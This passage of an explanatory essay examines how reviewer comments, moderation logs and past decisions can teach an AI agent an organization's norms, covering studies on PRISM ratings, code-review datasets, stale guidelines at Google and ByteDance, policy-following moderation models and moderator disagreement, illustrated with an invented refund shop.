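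Reviewers' explanations are therefore likely to be most reliable when the features that mattered were easy to notice and acceptable to mention. A reviewer who rejects code because it lacks tests will probably say so. A support worker who refuses a refund because the customer was rude may instead cite a rule about packaging, and may believe that was the reason. Nisbett and Wilson also expected explanations to become less accurate with time, which is a reason to prefer comments written at the time of the decision to explanations collected months later.

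### What people said they valued and what they rewarded

Chen and colleagues studied a similar question with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 of conversations between people and AI models. Their analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models. Participants first rated the importance of several qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then opened each conversation with a prompt, saw replies from up to four models, and scored each reply from 1 to 100.

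The researchers computed 12 features from the text of each response, seven meant to match qualities in the survey and five that the survey had not asked about. They used regression to compare responses to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how much the score changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? | Change in score |
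|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Yes (helpful and relevant) | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Few defects, such as cut-off text | Yes (well-written and coherent) | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Yes (safe) | +0.05 |

Length had the largest effect. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the seven meant to match the survey.

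Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who gave a quality high priority also rewarded it more. They modeled the weight that person i gave to feature k as

$$\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

where S_ik is how important the person said the matching quality was, compared with the other qualities. If people reward what they say they value, γ_k should be positive. Its average across the seven text features was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

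This result may be due more to the text features than to the participants. The feature for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalized words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual people found a response. When the researchers instead used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response, the average γ rose to 0.85. Participants tended to give higher scores to models that others considered strong on the qualities the scorer had prioritized. This pattern disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with perceptions of a different quality. Averaging many people's perceptions removes noise, which may explain part of the improvement, but the stated priorities clearly had some connection to the scores.

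The reasons people gave for particular choices were also closely related to how well they thought the response did on the quality in question, and only weakly to the text features. Since participants gave their reasons and perceptions together, after the conversation, some of the agreement may come from people making their answers consistent.

A general reason like this is hard for an agent to use. A code reviewer who values readability probably favors code that colleagues find readable, but an agent can't tell from the word "readability" whether to write shorter functions, longer names or more comments.

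### Concrete requests were more informative

Participants in PRISM could also write feedback in their own words, and Chen and colleagues used software to find requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when they scored responses, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. According to the model, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length 6.16 points less weight than someone who made no such requests, which would cancel the average preference for length. This is an extrapolation, since the software found a request for brevity from only 7% of participants.

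The relationship held when the researchers counted only earlier conversations, so the requests did predict later scores. What people say therefore has at least some connection to what they reward, even though the relative priorities from the survey did not predict how much weight people gave to length. By the researchers' estimate, the software found only about a fifth of the requests about length, so better detection might show a clearer relationship.

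The requests were less useful for explaining a particular decision. A request showed no detectable relationship to scores in the conversation it was about, so it may reflect a person's general taste more than the reason for that particular choice. The requests also barely improved predictions of which of two responses a person would score higher. A model without any personal information was correct 65.8% of the time, and adding the requests raised its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

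The typical participant had only six conversations, which made each person's weights hard to estimate. When the researchers estimated a person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates had almost no correlation. Slovic's brokers each judged 128 companies, and an experienced code reviewer may have made thousands of decisions, so an organization could estimate its reviewers' weights much more precisely.

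More decisions will help only if the reviewer has a fairly stable standard, and a reviewer without one can still write a confident comment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who rate AI responses often form a preference on the spot, or answer without having one. In two datasets, including PRISM, they found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depended on those raters, but not that the verdicts without them are correct.

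### Comments that ask for nothing

Many review comments aren't meant to give a reason or request a change. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 383 comments from a widely used dataset of 117,739, each paired with the code change it was about. Two researchers judged whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to write after seeing only that change. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.76) and, after discussing their disagreements, judged 184 comments (48%) unsuitable.

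| Cause | Comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No action requested | 98 | A question that only asks for clarification (56), or a remark that calls for no change (32) |
| Missing context | 61 | A point about code elsewhere in the file, or one that nobody could infer from the change alone |
| Unclear meaning | 25 | A vague or incomplete comment, or a reviewer who is unsure whether there is a problem |

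Many of the 61 comments with missing context may still be sound objections, and software that can see the whole file could learn from some of them. A question may also be a polite objection. If the author responds by rewriting the code, the reviewer may have wanted a change all along, but readers can't tell that from the comment alone.

The consequences are more serious for a model trained on these pairs as they stand, because it will learn to ask questions and make remarks in the style of a reviewer whether or not there is anything to object to. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on comments with missing context learns to guess, because the reason for the comment is not in its input.

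They also tried to filter out the unsuitable comments with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. They tested three sets of instructions, the most detailed of which described the causes in the table, and supplied the comments with and without the code. The best combination classified about two-thirds of the 383 comments correctly, while calling every comment suitable would have been correct for 52%. Among the comments it kept, 29% were unsuitable, down from 48%, but it discarded 40% of the suitable ones. Neither describing the causes nor including the code consistently improved the results. GPT-4o-mini rejected about nine out of ten comments when it had the code. Newer models may be much better at this, but filtering can't restore the missing context.

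Another option is to rewrite the comments. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, used a language model to make comments in a dataset of 176,613 code reviews clearer, shorter and more polite. Models trained on the rewritten comments generated better comments, and the rewritten comments were more useful for guiding code fixes. But rewriting everything made the comments too uniform, so in a second version the researchers left the good ones unchanged.

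The researchers intended to keep each comment's meaning, but rewriting could still remove evidence of how strongly a team holds a norm. For example, a model that rewrites for clarity may turn "Maybe rename this?" into "Rename this", and an agent could then treat a suggestion as a requirement.

### Describing a case is different from judging it

A comment can also be clear and accurate without giving a verdict. A reviewer who writes "this function is long" has not said that it is too long to approve. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023) tested whether people who identify the features a rule prohibits reach the same result as people who apply the rule.

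The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code and recruited online workers to label them. One group saw only factual questions about whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person answered yes to any of them. Another group saw the code and judged whether the case violated it. Twenty people in each group labeled each case.

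Under all four codes, people's answers to the factual questions implied more violations than people found when asked directly. For meals and pets, the average share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share who found one directly. For clothing and forum comments, the gap was less than 8 points. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the forum comments. Significant differences were generally more common in contentious cases, reaching 63% of the contentious meals.

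The difference may have arisen because people who saw the rule had a better idea of the setting. High skin exposure might mean something different in an office than at a party. To test this, the researchers gave a third group the factual questions and told them the purpose, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct judgments.

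Balagopalan and colleagues suggest instead that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistake could harm someone. Suppose a person thinks there is a probability p that a dog counts as "large". Let a be the cost of wrongly finding a violation and b the cost of wrongly missing one. Finding a violation is the better choice when the expected cost of doing so, (1 − p)a, is less than the expected cost of not doing so, pb. That gives

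$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is two-thirds. Someone who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then answer yes to "Is this dog large?" but no to "Does this dog break the rule against large dogs?" The study did not test this explanation directly, though it fits the larger differences in contentious cases.

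Models trained on the two kinds of label differed in the same way. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each kind, then compared their predictions with people's direct judgments of new cases. Under all four codes, the classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had judged there were none. On average, accuracy fell by about as much as it would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, training on direct judgments instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

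The codes were fictional, and the labelers were online workers who weren't responsible for enforcing them, so the gap could be larger or smaller among real reviewers. The comparison also defines direct judgments as correct. An organization might prefer the stricter results, but it should choose them deliberately.

Approvals and refusals in a feedback record are already judgments, so they are better training labels for this purpose than descriptions. Using tags or descriptive comments instead is risky. Suppose the invented shop has a rule against refunds for used items, and warehouse staff tag returns that show "signs of use". An agent that refuses every tagged return could be much harsher than the support workers, who may see the same marks and decide that the customer only tried the item on.

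### Reading comments together with outcomes

Comments are most useful as a source of possible norms for an organization to test against its decisions. Many rules may fit the same late refunds, including rules about price, timing and faults. If support workers often write that an item was faulty, the owner has a reason to test the rule about faults first, using cases where a faulty item was expensive or returned very late.

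Outcomes also help show how much force a comment had. Reviewers who regularly mention long functions but approve the code unchanged are probably giving advice, while those who keep withholding approval until the author shortens the function are enforcing a norm. Google's distinction between "unresolved" and "resolved" comments records some of this directly, but most teams would have to infer it from what happened next.

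Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers suggests another check. The owner could ask someone who knows only the written policy to guess the reason for each decision. Where the guesses match the comments, the support workers may only be citing the policy. The best places to look for an unwritten norm are the comments this person could not guess.

Comments can also reveal a feature that is missing from the rest of the record. In the earlier example, support workers granted 70 of the 100 late requests that looked identical to the model. Suppose that in their comments on 20 of the granted requests, workers mention that the customer had phoned before the deadline. The owner checks the phone log and finds that 45 of the 100 customers had called in time. Of those, 43 got a refund, compared with 27 of the other 55. The workers seem to have treated an early call as a request made on time, though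 they usually didn't write it down. The owner needs the phone log because workers may mention a call only when they have to justify a refund, so the comments alone would not have revealed the two customers who called in time and were refused.

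## What happens when the record is out of date?

Two similar requests can get different decisions because the shop's practice changed between them. Suppose the manager who liked holiday extensions left partway through the invented refund record. Before the manager left, support workers granted 480 of 600 late requests, or 80%. Afterwards they granted 80 of 400, or 20%. Over the whole record they granted 560 of 1,000, or 56%, which is far from the rate in either period.

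If the model isn't given dates, it minimizes cross-entropy loss by assigning every late request a 0.56 probability of being granted. An agent that picks the more likely decision will then grant them all, although current support workers refuse 80%. The average loss is 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 for a coin flip, so the owner might conclude that decisions on late refunds are mostly arbitrary. If the model is also given the period each request came from, the best probabilities are 0.8 for the earlier period and 0.2 for the current one, and the loss falls to 0.50.

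Testing the agent on a random sample of the record would hide the problem. The agent would agree with about 56% of the sampled decisions, but with only 20% of the recent ones.

### Google's AutoCommenter and the Python import rule

Google had a problem with an outdated norm in 2022 in AutoCommenter, a tool it trained on reviewers' comments that linked to a best-practice document. Vijayvergiya and colleagues used about 800,000 examples, each pairing a source file with the location of a reviewer's comment and the URL of the guideline it linked to. The model learned which links reviewers tend to attach to which code. Its input did not include the guideline's text, so its predictions stayed the same when someone edited a guideline.

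In July 2022 Google released the tool to about 3,000 volunteers. Within a few days they had filed a large number of complaints, many about a single guideline on Python imports. Python 3.9 had changed the standard source for some type names, and Google had updated its guideline in early 2022. Some of the training comments predated that update and enforced the old version.

The problem became apparent only when people used the tool. The team had tested the model on comments newer than its training data, but one guideline among hundreds has little effect on an average score.

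The thorough solution was for Google to rebuild the dataset without the old examples, then train, evaluate and release the model again. Until then, it would still have had to switch the tool off or block the bad predictions. The team chose to block them with filters that look for particular patterns in the source code. A filter takes effect immediately and can block predictions about one part of a guideline without blocking the rest. But the outdated norm remains in the model's weights, so the filter has to stay until a corrected model replaces the old one.

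### Advice that is correct but not worth giving

Developers also disliked some advice that was still current. After several months, the share of positive reactions among the tool's comments that received feedback had leveled off at about 54%. Fifteen developers from other teams rated about 370 of these comments in April 2023, without seeing the original reactions, and found 60% useful.

Their ratings pointed to 17 guidelines that produced unhelpful comments. Leaving out comments on those guidelines raised the useful ratio from 54% to 66% on the original feedback, and from 60% to 74% on the new ratings. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the researchers recalculated the ratio on the same comments they had used to choose the 17. They then suppressed five more guidelines and rewrote the summaries of the most common ones, which brought the ratio to their target of 80%.

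The raters described different problems from the import rule. Some guidelines were too long for an author to tell which part applied, and the model misinterpreted others. Some comments were correct but trivial, such as those about a missing period at the end of a code comment, which human reviewers often let pass.

Outdated advice and trivial advice need different corrections. A developer who followed the old import rule would have moved away from Google's current standard, so no future model should be trained on those examples. The rule about periods is still valid, and Google may want an agent to follow it when writing code, even if it doesn't want the agent to interrupt people over it. Deleting those examples as outdated could also stop the agent from following the rule in its own code.

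ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, looks specifically for correct advice that developers ignore. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer with 219 rules and two measures of how well each rule works. One is precision, which people judge from a sample of the rule's comments. The other is the "Outdated Rate", the share of comments that developers saw and whose flagged lines later changed. "Outdated" here refers to the changed code, not to stale norms, so a high rate is a good sign. If a rule has high precision but a persistently low Outdated Rate, ByteDance considers dropping it. In one case, a developer disliked a correct comment that objected to an unexplained "100" in the code.

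After ByteDance began removing weak rules for the Go programming language, the Outdated Rate rose from about 20% to 26.7%. Removing the least-followed rules would raise the average even if the remaining comments were no better than before. Important rules can also score low. Developers changed the flagged lines after only 11.5% of warnings about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers run their own database commands, compared with 31.5% of comments about spelling. The SQL injection figure is imprecise because there were few such warnings, but a company that retired rules by this rate alone could lose a security check and keep the spelling rule.

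Neither measure reliably detects a stale norm. Developers may go along with outdated advice, and the people who judge precision may still be using the old standard.

### How quickly do norms change?

Researchers have measured changes in written rules and moderation teams more directly than changes in enforcement. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) compared snapshots of 316 subreddits, taken an average of 37 days apart between September 2020 and May 2022. Rules changed in 10% of the intervals between snapshots, and the moderation team changed in 31%. At that pace, a typical year would include about one interval with a rule change and three with a change of moderators.

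New moderators may interpret the same rule differently, so enforcement could change while the written rules stay the same. The study did not test this, and a team that gains one member may enforce the rules exactly as before. All 316 subreddits studied had had a publicized conflict involving moderators, and many were very large, so quieter communities may change more slowly.

Some kinds of rule seem to last longer than others, so the norms in a record may not all go out of date at the same speed. For each type of rule, *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* counted how often the number of such rules in a subreddit changed, then divided by the number of such rules in the snapshots. Rules about enforcement changed most, at 1.08 changes per recorded rule, and rules on harassment and off-topic posts changed least, at 0.70. The paper calls the latter "rarely revised", which overstates the gap.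 A language model sorted the rules into types and matched the human consensus only 67% of the time, so some apparent changes may be sorting errors.

If software made some of the decisions, the record can also shift because a supplier changed its model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked five AI models and found that four of them changed how often they refused over time. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1, but it had not documented the fluctuations within topics. A learner could mistake such a shift for a new norm, even though nobody in the organization had changed their mind.

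### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Split the record by date | The date of the change | Too few recent cases, and the loss of old norms that still hold |
| Give recent cases more weight | A choice of how fast old cases fade | Rare norms fade along with stale ones |
| Delete or relabel affected cases | A search for every case the change affects, and retraining if the model was fine-tuned | Missed cases keep teaching the old norm |
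| Suppress predictions | A filter for each known problem | The stale norm stays in the weights |
| Retire learned rules | Evidence that a rule no longer applies | A rule that is seldom needed looks like a dead one |
| Give the model the current policy | A clear written policy, and a model that follows it | Tacit norms drop out |

Retraining can be quick. Atlassian can fine-tune its comment ranker, a fairly small model, within a few hours, although somebody still has to find the outdated examples and check the new model before release. A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that a norm has changed, since Atlassian's ranker also performed worse with new teams.

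### Why recent cases are not always the best guide

Splitting the record works well in the refund example if the owner knows when practice changed. The 400 recent requests give the current rate of 20% directly. Without a known date, the owner could let older cases count for less. If each request from before the change has weight w and each later one has weight 1, the model's best estimate of the probability of a refund is

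$$\frac{480w + 80}{600w + 400}$$

The estimate is 56% with w = 1. It falls below 50% once w is less than two-thirds, so even mild weighting stops the agent from granting everything. Getting close to the true rate takes much heavier weighting, since the estimate is still 25% with w = 1/16.

Such heavy weighting can make a model lose a norm that is old, rarely applied and still valid. Suppose 12 of the earlier late requests were for recalled products, and support workers granted all of them. The shop still wants to refund recalled products, but there has been no recall since. Then one more customer asks for a late refund on a recalled item, and a new support worker refuses by mistake. Counted equally, these 13 decisions favor a refund by 12 to 1. With a weight of 1/16 each, the 12 refunds count as 0.75 of a case in total, and the mistaken refusal counts as one. The model's estimate of the chance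 of a refund drops to 0.75/1.75, or 43%, and an agent that picks the more likely decision will refuse the next such customer. Splitting the record would be worse, because only the mistake would remain.

A past decision becomes outdated when the organization changes the norm behind it, regardless of the decision's age. For common situations, new decisions soon show whether the norm has changed. For recalls, serious fraud or security failures, there may be no new decisions for years, and the organization may most need its older staff's judgment in these cases. Instead of discarding decisions by age, the owner could discard the old ones on ordinary late requests and keep those on recalls, but this requires knowing what changed as well as when.

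Training an existing model further on recent decisions carries a similar risk. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, warns that adapting moderation models to new policies can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses what it learned earlier as new training changes its weights. If the new examples include no recalls, the training does nothing to preserve the old norm.

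### Relabeling cases after a policy change

An organization can correct the decisions in old cases instead of discarding the cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,000 posts from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu. Twenty moderators had labeled each post with one of four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. Experts then added four exemptions to the policy, including one for posts that only give legal information and one for factual accounts of a single person's behavior. The exemptions changed the correct label for 10,000 posts.

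For a model fine-tuned on the task, precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% and recall from 76.6% to 65.6%, averaged over the four levels. These scores are close to the roughly 62% we would expect from a model that ignored the revision, since it would still get about 77% of the unaffected four-fifths right and nearly all of the rest wrong.

The researchers' own system, CaseLaw, stores its norms in a library of cases. One model describes each post in a standard format that includes the most telling phrases, and software finds the 16 most similar posts in the library. Each match that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label, and the new post gets the label with the most votes. Moderators change the policy by editing the labels, without changing the models. CaseLaw's precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%.

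The comparison favors CaseLaw, because it received revised labels while the fine-tuned model apparently was not retrained. It also shows how well relabeling works when the corrections are already available, since the researchers had revised labels for the whole benchmark. In ordinary use, moderators would search for affected cases by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, then check the results. The study does not report how many cases such a search would miss, and each missed case would still count in favor of the old policy.

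Relabeling takes more work than deletion but keeps the library large. When Lu and colleagues cut the library from 40,000 cases to 20,000, the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 78.4%, and with 1,000 cases it was 64.0%. An organization that deletes every case from before a policy change could therefore lose accuracy on the cases the change didn't affect.

### When should a learned rule be retired?

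Learned rules are easy to delete, but someone has to decide to delete them. GA technologies had deployed 544 rules in Kleene. It deleted 36 of them before the 65-day study and only one during it, even though 44% of the rules that had a chance to be used were never cited.

A lack of citations is weak evidence that a rule is stale. Asada and colleagues calculated that if Kleene's citations had been assigned at random to the rules within each repository, 28% of the rules would still have gone uncited. Frequent citations don't prove that a rule is useful either. In one set of 79 comments that cited rules, 45 asked for no change, often because the author had already done what the rule required or could reasonably put it off.

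The researchers also tested whether a team could choose in advance which rules to keep, using features such as a rule's length and whether it included an example. Keeping the half that ranked highest on these features would have kept 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment, compared with 49.2% for a random half. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Asada and colleagues recommend logging the rules the AI consulted and judged irrelevant as well as those it cited, which would help separate rules it considered and set aside from rules it never looked at. Bugbot disables rules that draw negative feedback, but this works only for rules that come up. For a rule about a rare situation, the only reliable test may be to ask the people responsible whether they still hold it.

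### Models that read the current policy

If the model reads the written policy each time it makes a decision, the organization can change the model's behavior by editing the policy. But the model may instead recognize a familiar kind of case and apply the standard it learned in training. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, designed a training method to prevent this. CoPE is a 9-billion-weight model built on Google's Gemma 2. It reads a policy and a piece of text, then outputs 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't.

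Contradictory example training shows the model the same text under policies that require opposite answers. In the invented shop, a request on day 35 would appear once with a 45-day policy and the answer "grant", and again with a 30-day policy and the answer "refuse". The model can't get both answers right by memorizing the request, so it has to use the policy.

This works only if each policy has a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the researchers wrote a policy and had a language model rephrase it without changing the meaning. An AI labeling tool then applied both versions to the same texts. People reviewed only the texts where the labels differed, and revised the policy until the labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. The researchers then wrote stricter and looser versions of each policy, and in some areas changed individual definitions, such as which groups a hate speech policy protects.

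CoPE was tested on texts and policy versions excluded from its training. Its F1 score was 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and 73% for harassment, compared with 30%. Both models scored 88% for self-harm. They also tied at 84% on a public hate speech dataset labeled outside the project.

These results are good evidence that a small model can follow variations of a policy without retraining, but weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of policy, because the test versions covered the same subjects as the training versions. In the researchers' own datasets, people did not check labels on which both wordings agreed, so mistakes the labeling tool made under both wordings could count as correct answers. CoPE has been tested only in English, and the method excludes policies that depend on judging someone's intentions or whether a claim is true.

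Other specialized models may not respond to a new policy at all. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, which was trained to detect a fixed set of harms, scored an F1 of 0.14 on a random sample of posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. An organization should therefore test whether changing the policy changes the model's decisions.

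Majumdar and colleagues also tested the same models with a written policy instead of examples of past decisions. With Gemini 3.5, the best version of each approach scored almost the same on the random posts, 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so the comparison could not detect a modest difference. With examples, the commercial models took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, and the freely downloadable models were more than six times slower. If the two approaches are about equally accurate, the policy is the better choice where one exists, because it is cheaper to use and easier to update.

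In the invented shop, an agent that followed the 30-day policy would immediately stop granting the former manager's holiday extensions, but it would also refuse the one in five late requests that current support workers still grant.

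## What does a model learn when reviewers disagreed?

Current support workers in the invented shop grant one in five late requests, so two workers who handled the same request might easily decide differently. One may have made a mistake or known something the other didn't, or they may disagree about what the shop should do. An agent should ignore the mistakes, but if it also ignores a real disagreement, it will follow one side's view without anyone having decided that it should.

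### How often do moderators overrule each other?

Most feedback records don't show disagreement because only one person decides each case. Moderation logs show some of it, since a second moderator can reverse the first. In their five years of Reddit logs, Alipour and colleagues counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases account for 578,000 of the 4.3 million actions, or 13.54%. Each disputed case has at least two actions, so these cases cover at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the logs, or 8%. The researchers describe the disputed share as one in seven cases, but that is the share of actions.

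Bots started many of these disputes. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and people often restored it. One filter for a banned topic removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren". When a human moderator acted first, they approved the comment 69% of the time.

Most entries lack a usable reason, so the logs seldom show why people disagreed. Where moderators or bots did give reasons, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting violations were more common among the undisputed cases. Anyone can check a comment's length, but deciding whether someone is trolling requires judging what they meant.

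Alipour and colleagues compared 11,587 pairs of opposing actions in disputes between people. The moderator who reversed an action had served 51 days longer on average than the one who took it. The researchers conclude that experts correct less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among people who became moderators over a span of 13 years, and in many cases the newer moderator must have reversed the more senior one. Seniority may also affect who feels entitled to overrule a colleague, whether or not they are right.

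The 24 subreddits are mostly political or controversial ones that chose to publish their logs, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere. But the logs also don't record cases where a moderator would have disagreed but never saw the comment.

### How often would two careful reviewers agree?

Suppose the invented shop's tacit norm is to refund late requests for faulty items and refuse the rest. Each support worker applies the norm correctly 90% of the time, and their slips are independent. Two workers who handle the same request agree if both are right or both are wrong:

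$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

If two reviewers hold the same norm but each independently makes a mistake on 10% of approve-or-reject requests, they will disagree on 18% of them. A model that has learned the norm perfectly will match only 90% of the recorded decisions. If the owner requires a 95% match, a model can pass only by also predicting some of the mistakes.

The owner can also use this calculation to estimate how accurate the workers are. If two workers independently review a sample of requests and agree on a share *a* of them, each worker's accuracy *q* is

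$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 68%, for example, implies an accuracy of 80%. The formula assumes that there are two possible decisions, that the workers are equally accurate and right more often than wrong, and that their mistakes are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree more often and the accuracy estimate will be too high.

Disputed cases test a model much less reliably than the record as a whole. When two equally accurate reviewers disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If the record keeps only the later decision, that decision will be wrong in half the disputes, and even a perfect model will match it only half the time. A more accurate second reviewer helps only somewhat. If the first reviewer is 90% accurate and the second 95%, the second is right and the first wrong on 9.5% of requests, and the reverse happens on 4.5%, so the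 later decision is correct in 68% of disputes.

### Why language models score badly on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues measured how hard each case was by how much the comment's text helps a model predict the final decision. The measure is called pointwise V-information, or PVI:

$$\text{PVI} = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

Here *x* is the text and *y* is the decision. The first probability comes from a model that reads the text, and the second depends only on how common each decision is. The researchers used a sample of 24,000 cases with equal numbers of removals and approvals, so the second probability is about one half. A case that the model predicts correctly with certainty then scores 1, and a case where the text doesn't help scores 0. Confident wrong predictions score below 0. One harmless-looking comment that called something "a good experiment" scored −2.9 because moderators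 removed it and the model had given removal a probability of only 7%.

Cases on which people disagreed were generally harder than those people handled without dispute. Cases in which people overruled a bot were easier, probably because many of the bots' mistakes were obvious. The researchers also asked six language models to decide the cases. For four of these models, the table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals.

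| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a balanced sample, so Llama, the best model overall, did little or no better than chance on disputes between people. It scored only 0.61 on undisputed cases. The models had the subreddit's name, description and rules, but not the conversation around the comment. None had trained on the logs, so the scores don't show how well a model could do after learning from past decisions.

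Alipour and colleagues argue that disputed cases are inherently difficult and that more capable models may not be enough. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because PVI depends on the model and its input. They used RoBERTa, an older language model, and gave it only the comment. A stronger model that was also given the conversation might classify some of these cases easily.

The scores may also reflect faulty labels, because the researchers treated the last action as correct. If the moderators in a dispute were about equally reliable, the last action is close to random, and even a model that had learned the norm perfectly would score about 0.5. The scores therefore don't show whether the problem is in the model or the labels.

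Removing the disputed cases would still leave unreliable decisions in the record. Undisputed cases that involved a bot were about as hard to predict as disputes between people. Many of these bot cases may have gone undisputed only because nobody checked what the bot did.

### How a model can outperform the people it learned from

Random mistakes by reviewers do less harm in training data than in test data. If the shop's workers grant about 90 of 100 late requests for faulty items and refuse the rest by mistake, an agent that picks the more likely decision will grant all 100, and so make fewer mistakes than the workers did.

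Psychologists noticed this effect when they used policy capturing to model expert judges. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a regression model to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models, and 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they were fitted to. 72% of the models still did better when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

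The lens model formula explains why. A regression model always gives the same answer to the same case, so its consistency R_s is 1 and its accuracy is G R_e. Its advantage over the judge is

$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

The first term is the gain from removing inconsistency. The second is the loss of anything useful the judge knew that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the model was slightly more accurate than the psychologist.

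*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a similar result from a 1971 study of graduate admissions. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But in the much larger set of studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of them. They calculated the 0.64 from the formula instead of testing the models on new cases.

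Models do not always outperform judges. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models had a smaller advantage over experienced judges, though Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found no clear effect of expertise. Kaufmann and Wittmann's review includes several tasks where the judges did better, such as one where clinicians estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests.

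The models of judges may also have succeeded because they were consistent and counted each cue in the right direction, not because they had learned how much each cue should matter. Dawes reports that when researchers gave the cues random weights, keeping only the direction in which each cue should count, the resulting models averaged 0.30 on Goldberg's data, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. A model with equal weights reached 0.34. An agent that makes fewer slips than its reviewers may similarly have failed to learn their finer judgment.

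### Why shared errors survive

Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about the evidence, a model of them will have the same ones. Goldberg's results are consistent with this. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings removed much of their individual inconsistency and raised the correlation with the diagnoses to 0.35, but the best possible weighting of the same 11 scores reached 0.46. Much of that gap probably comes from mistakes the psychologists shared in weighting the scores.

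Suppose a training manual in the invented shop wrongly told every support worker that refurbished items never qualify for a late refund. Of 100 late requests for faulty refurbished items, the workers refuse 90 and grant 10 by accident. The model learns that a refusal has a probability of 0.9, and the agent refuses all 100. The agent treats the 10 refunds as slips, but they are the only decisions the owner would have wanted.

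Agreement statistics would not reveal the problem, because two workers would agree on 82% of these requests, the same rate as on requests where the manual is right. Taking the majority vote of three workers would make things worse, because the majority would refuse 97% of the time. More data would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. The same is true of an error that mainly affects one group of customers.

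The shop enforces a norm of refusing refurbished items, so the owner would have to check something other than the decisions, such as the manual, to discover the mistake.

### When is disagreement an error?

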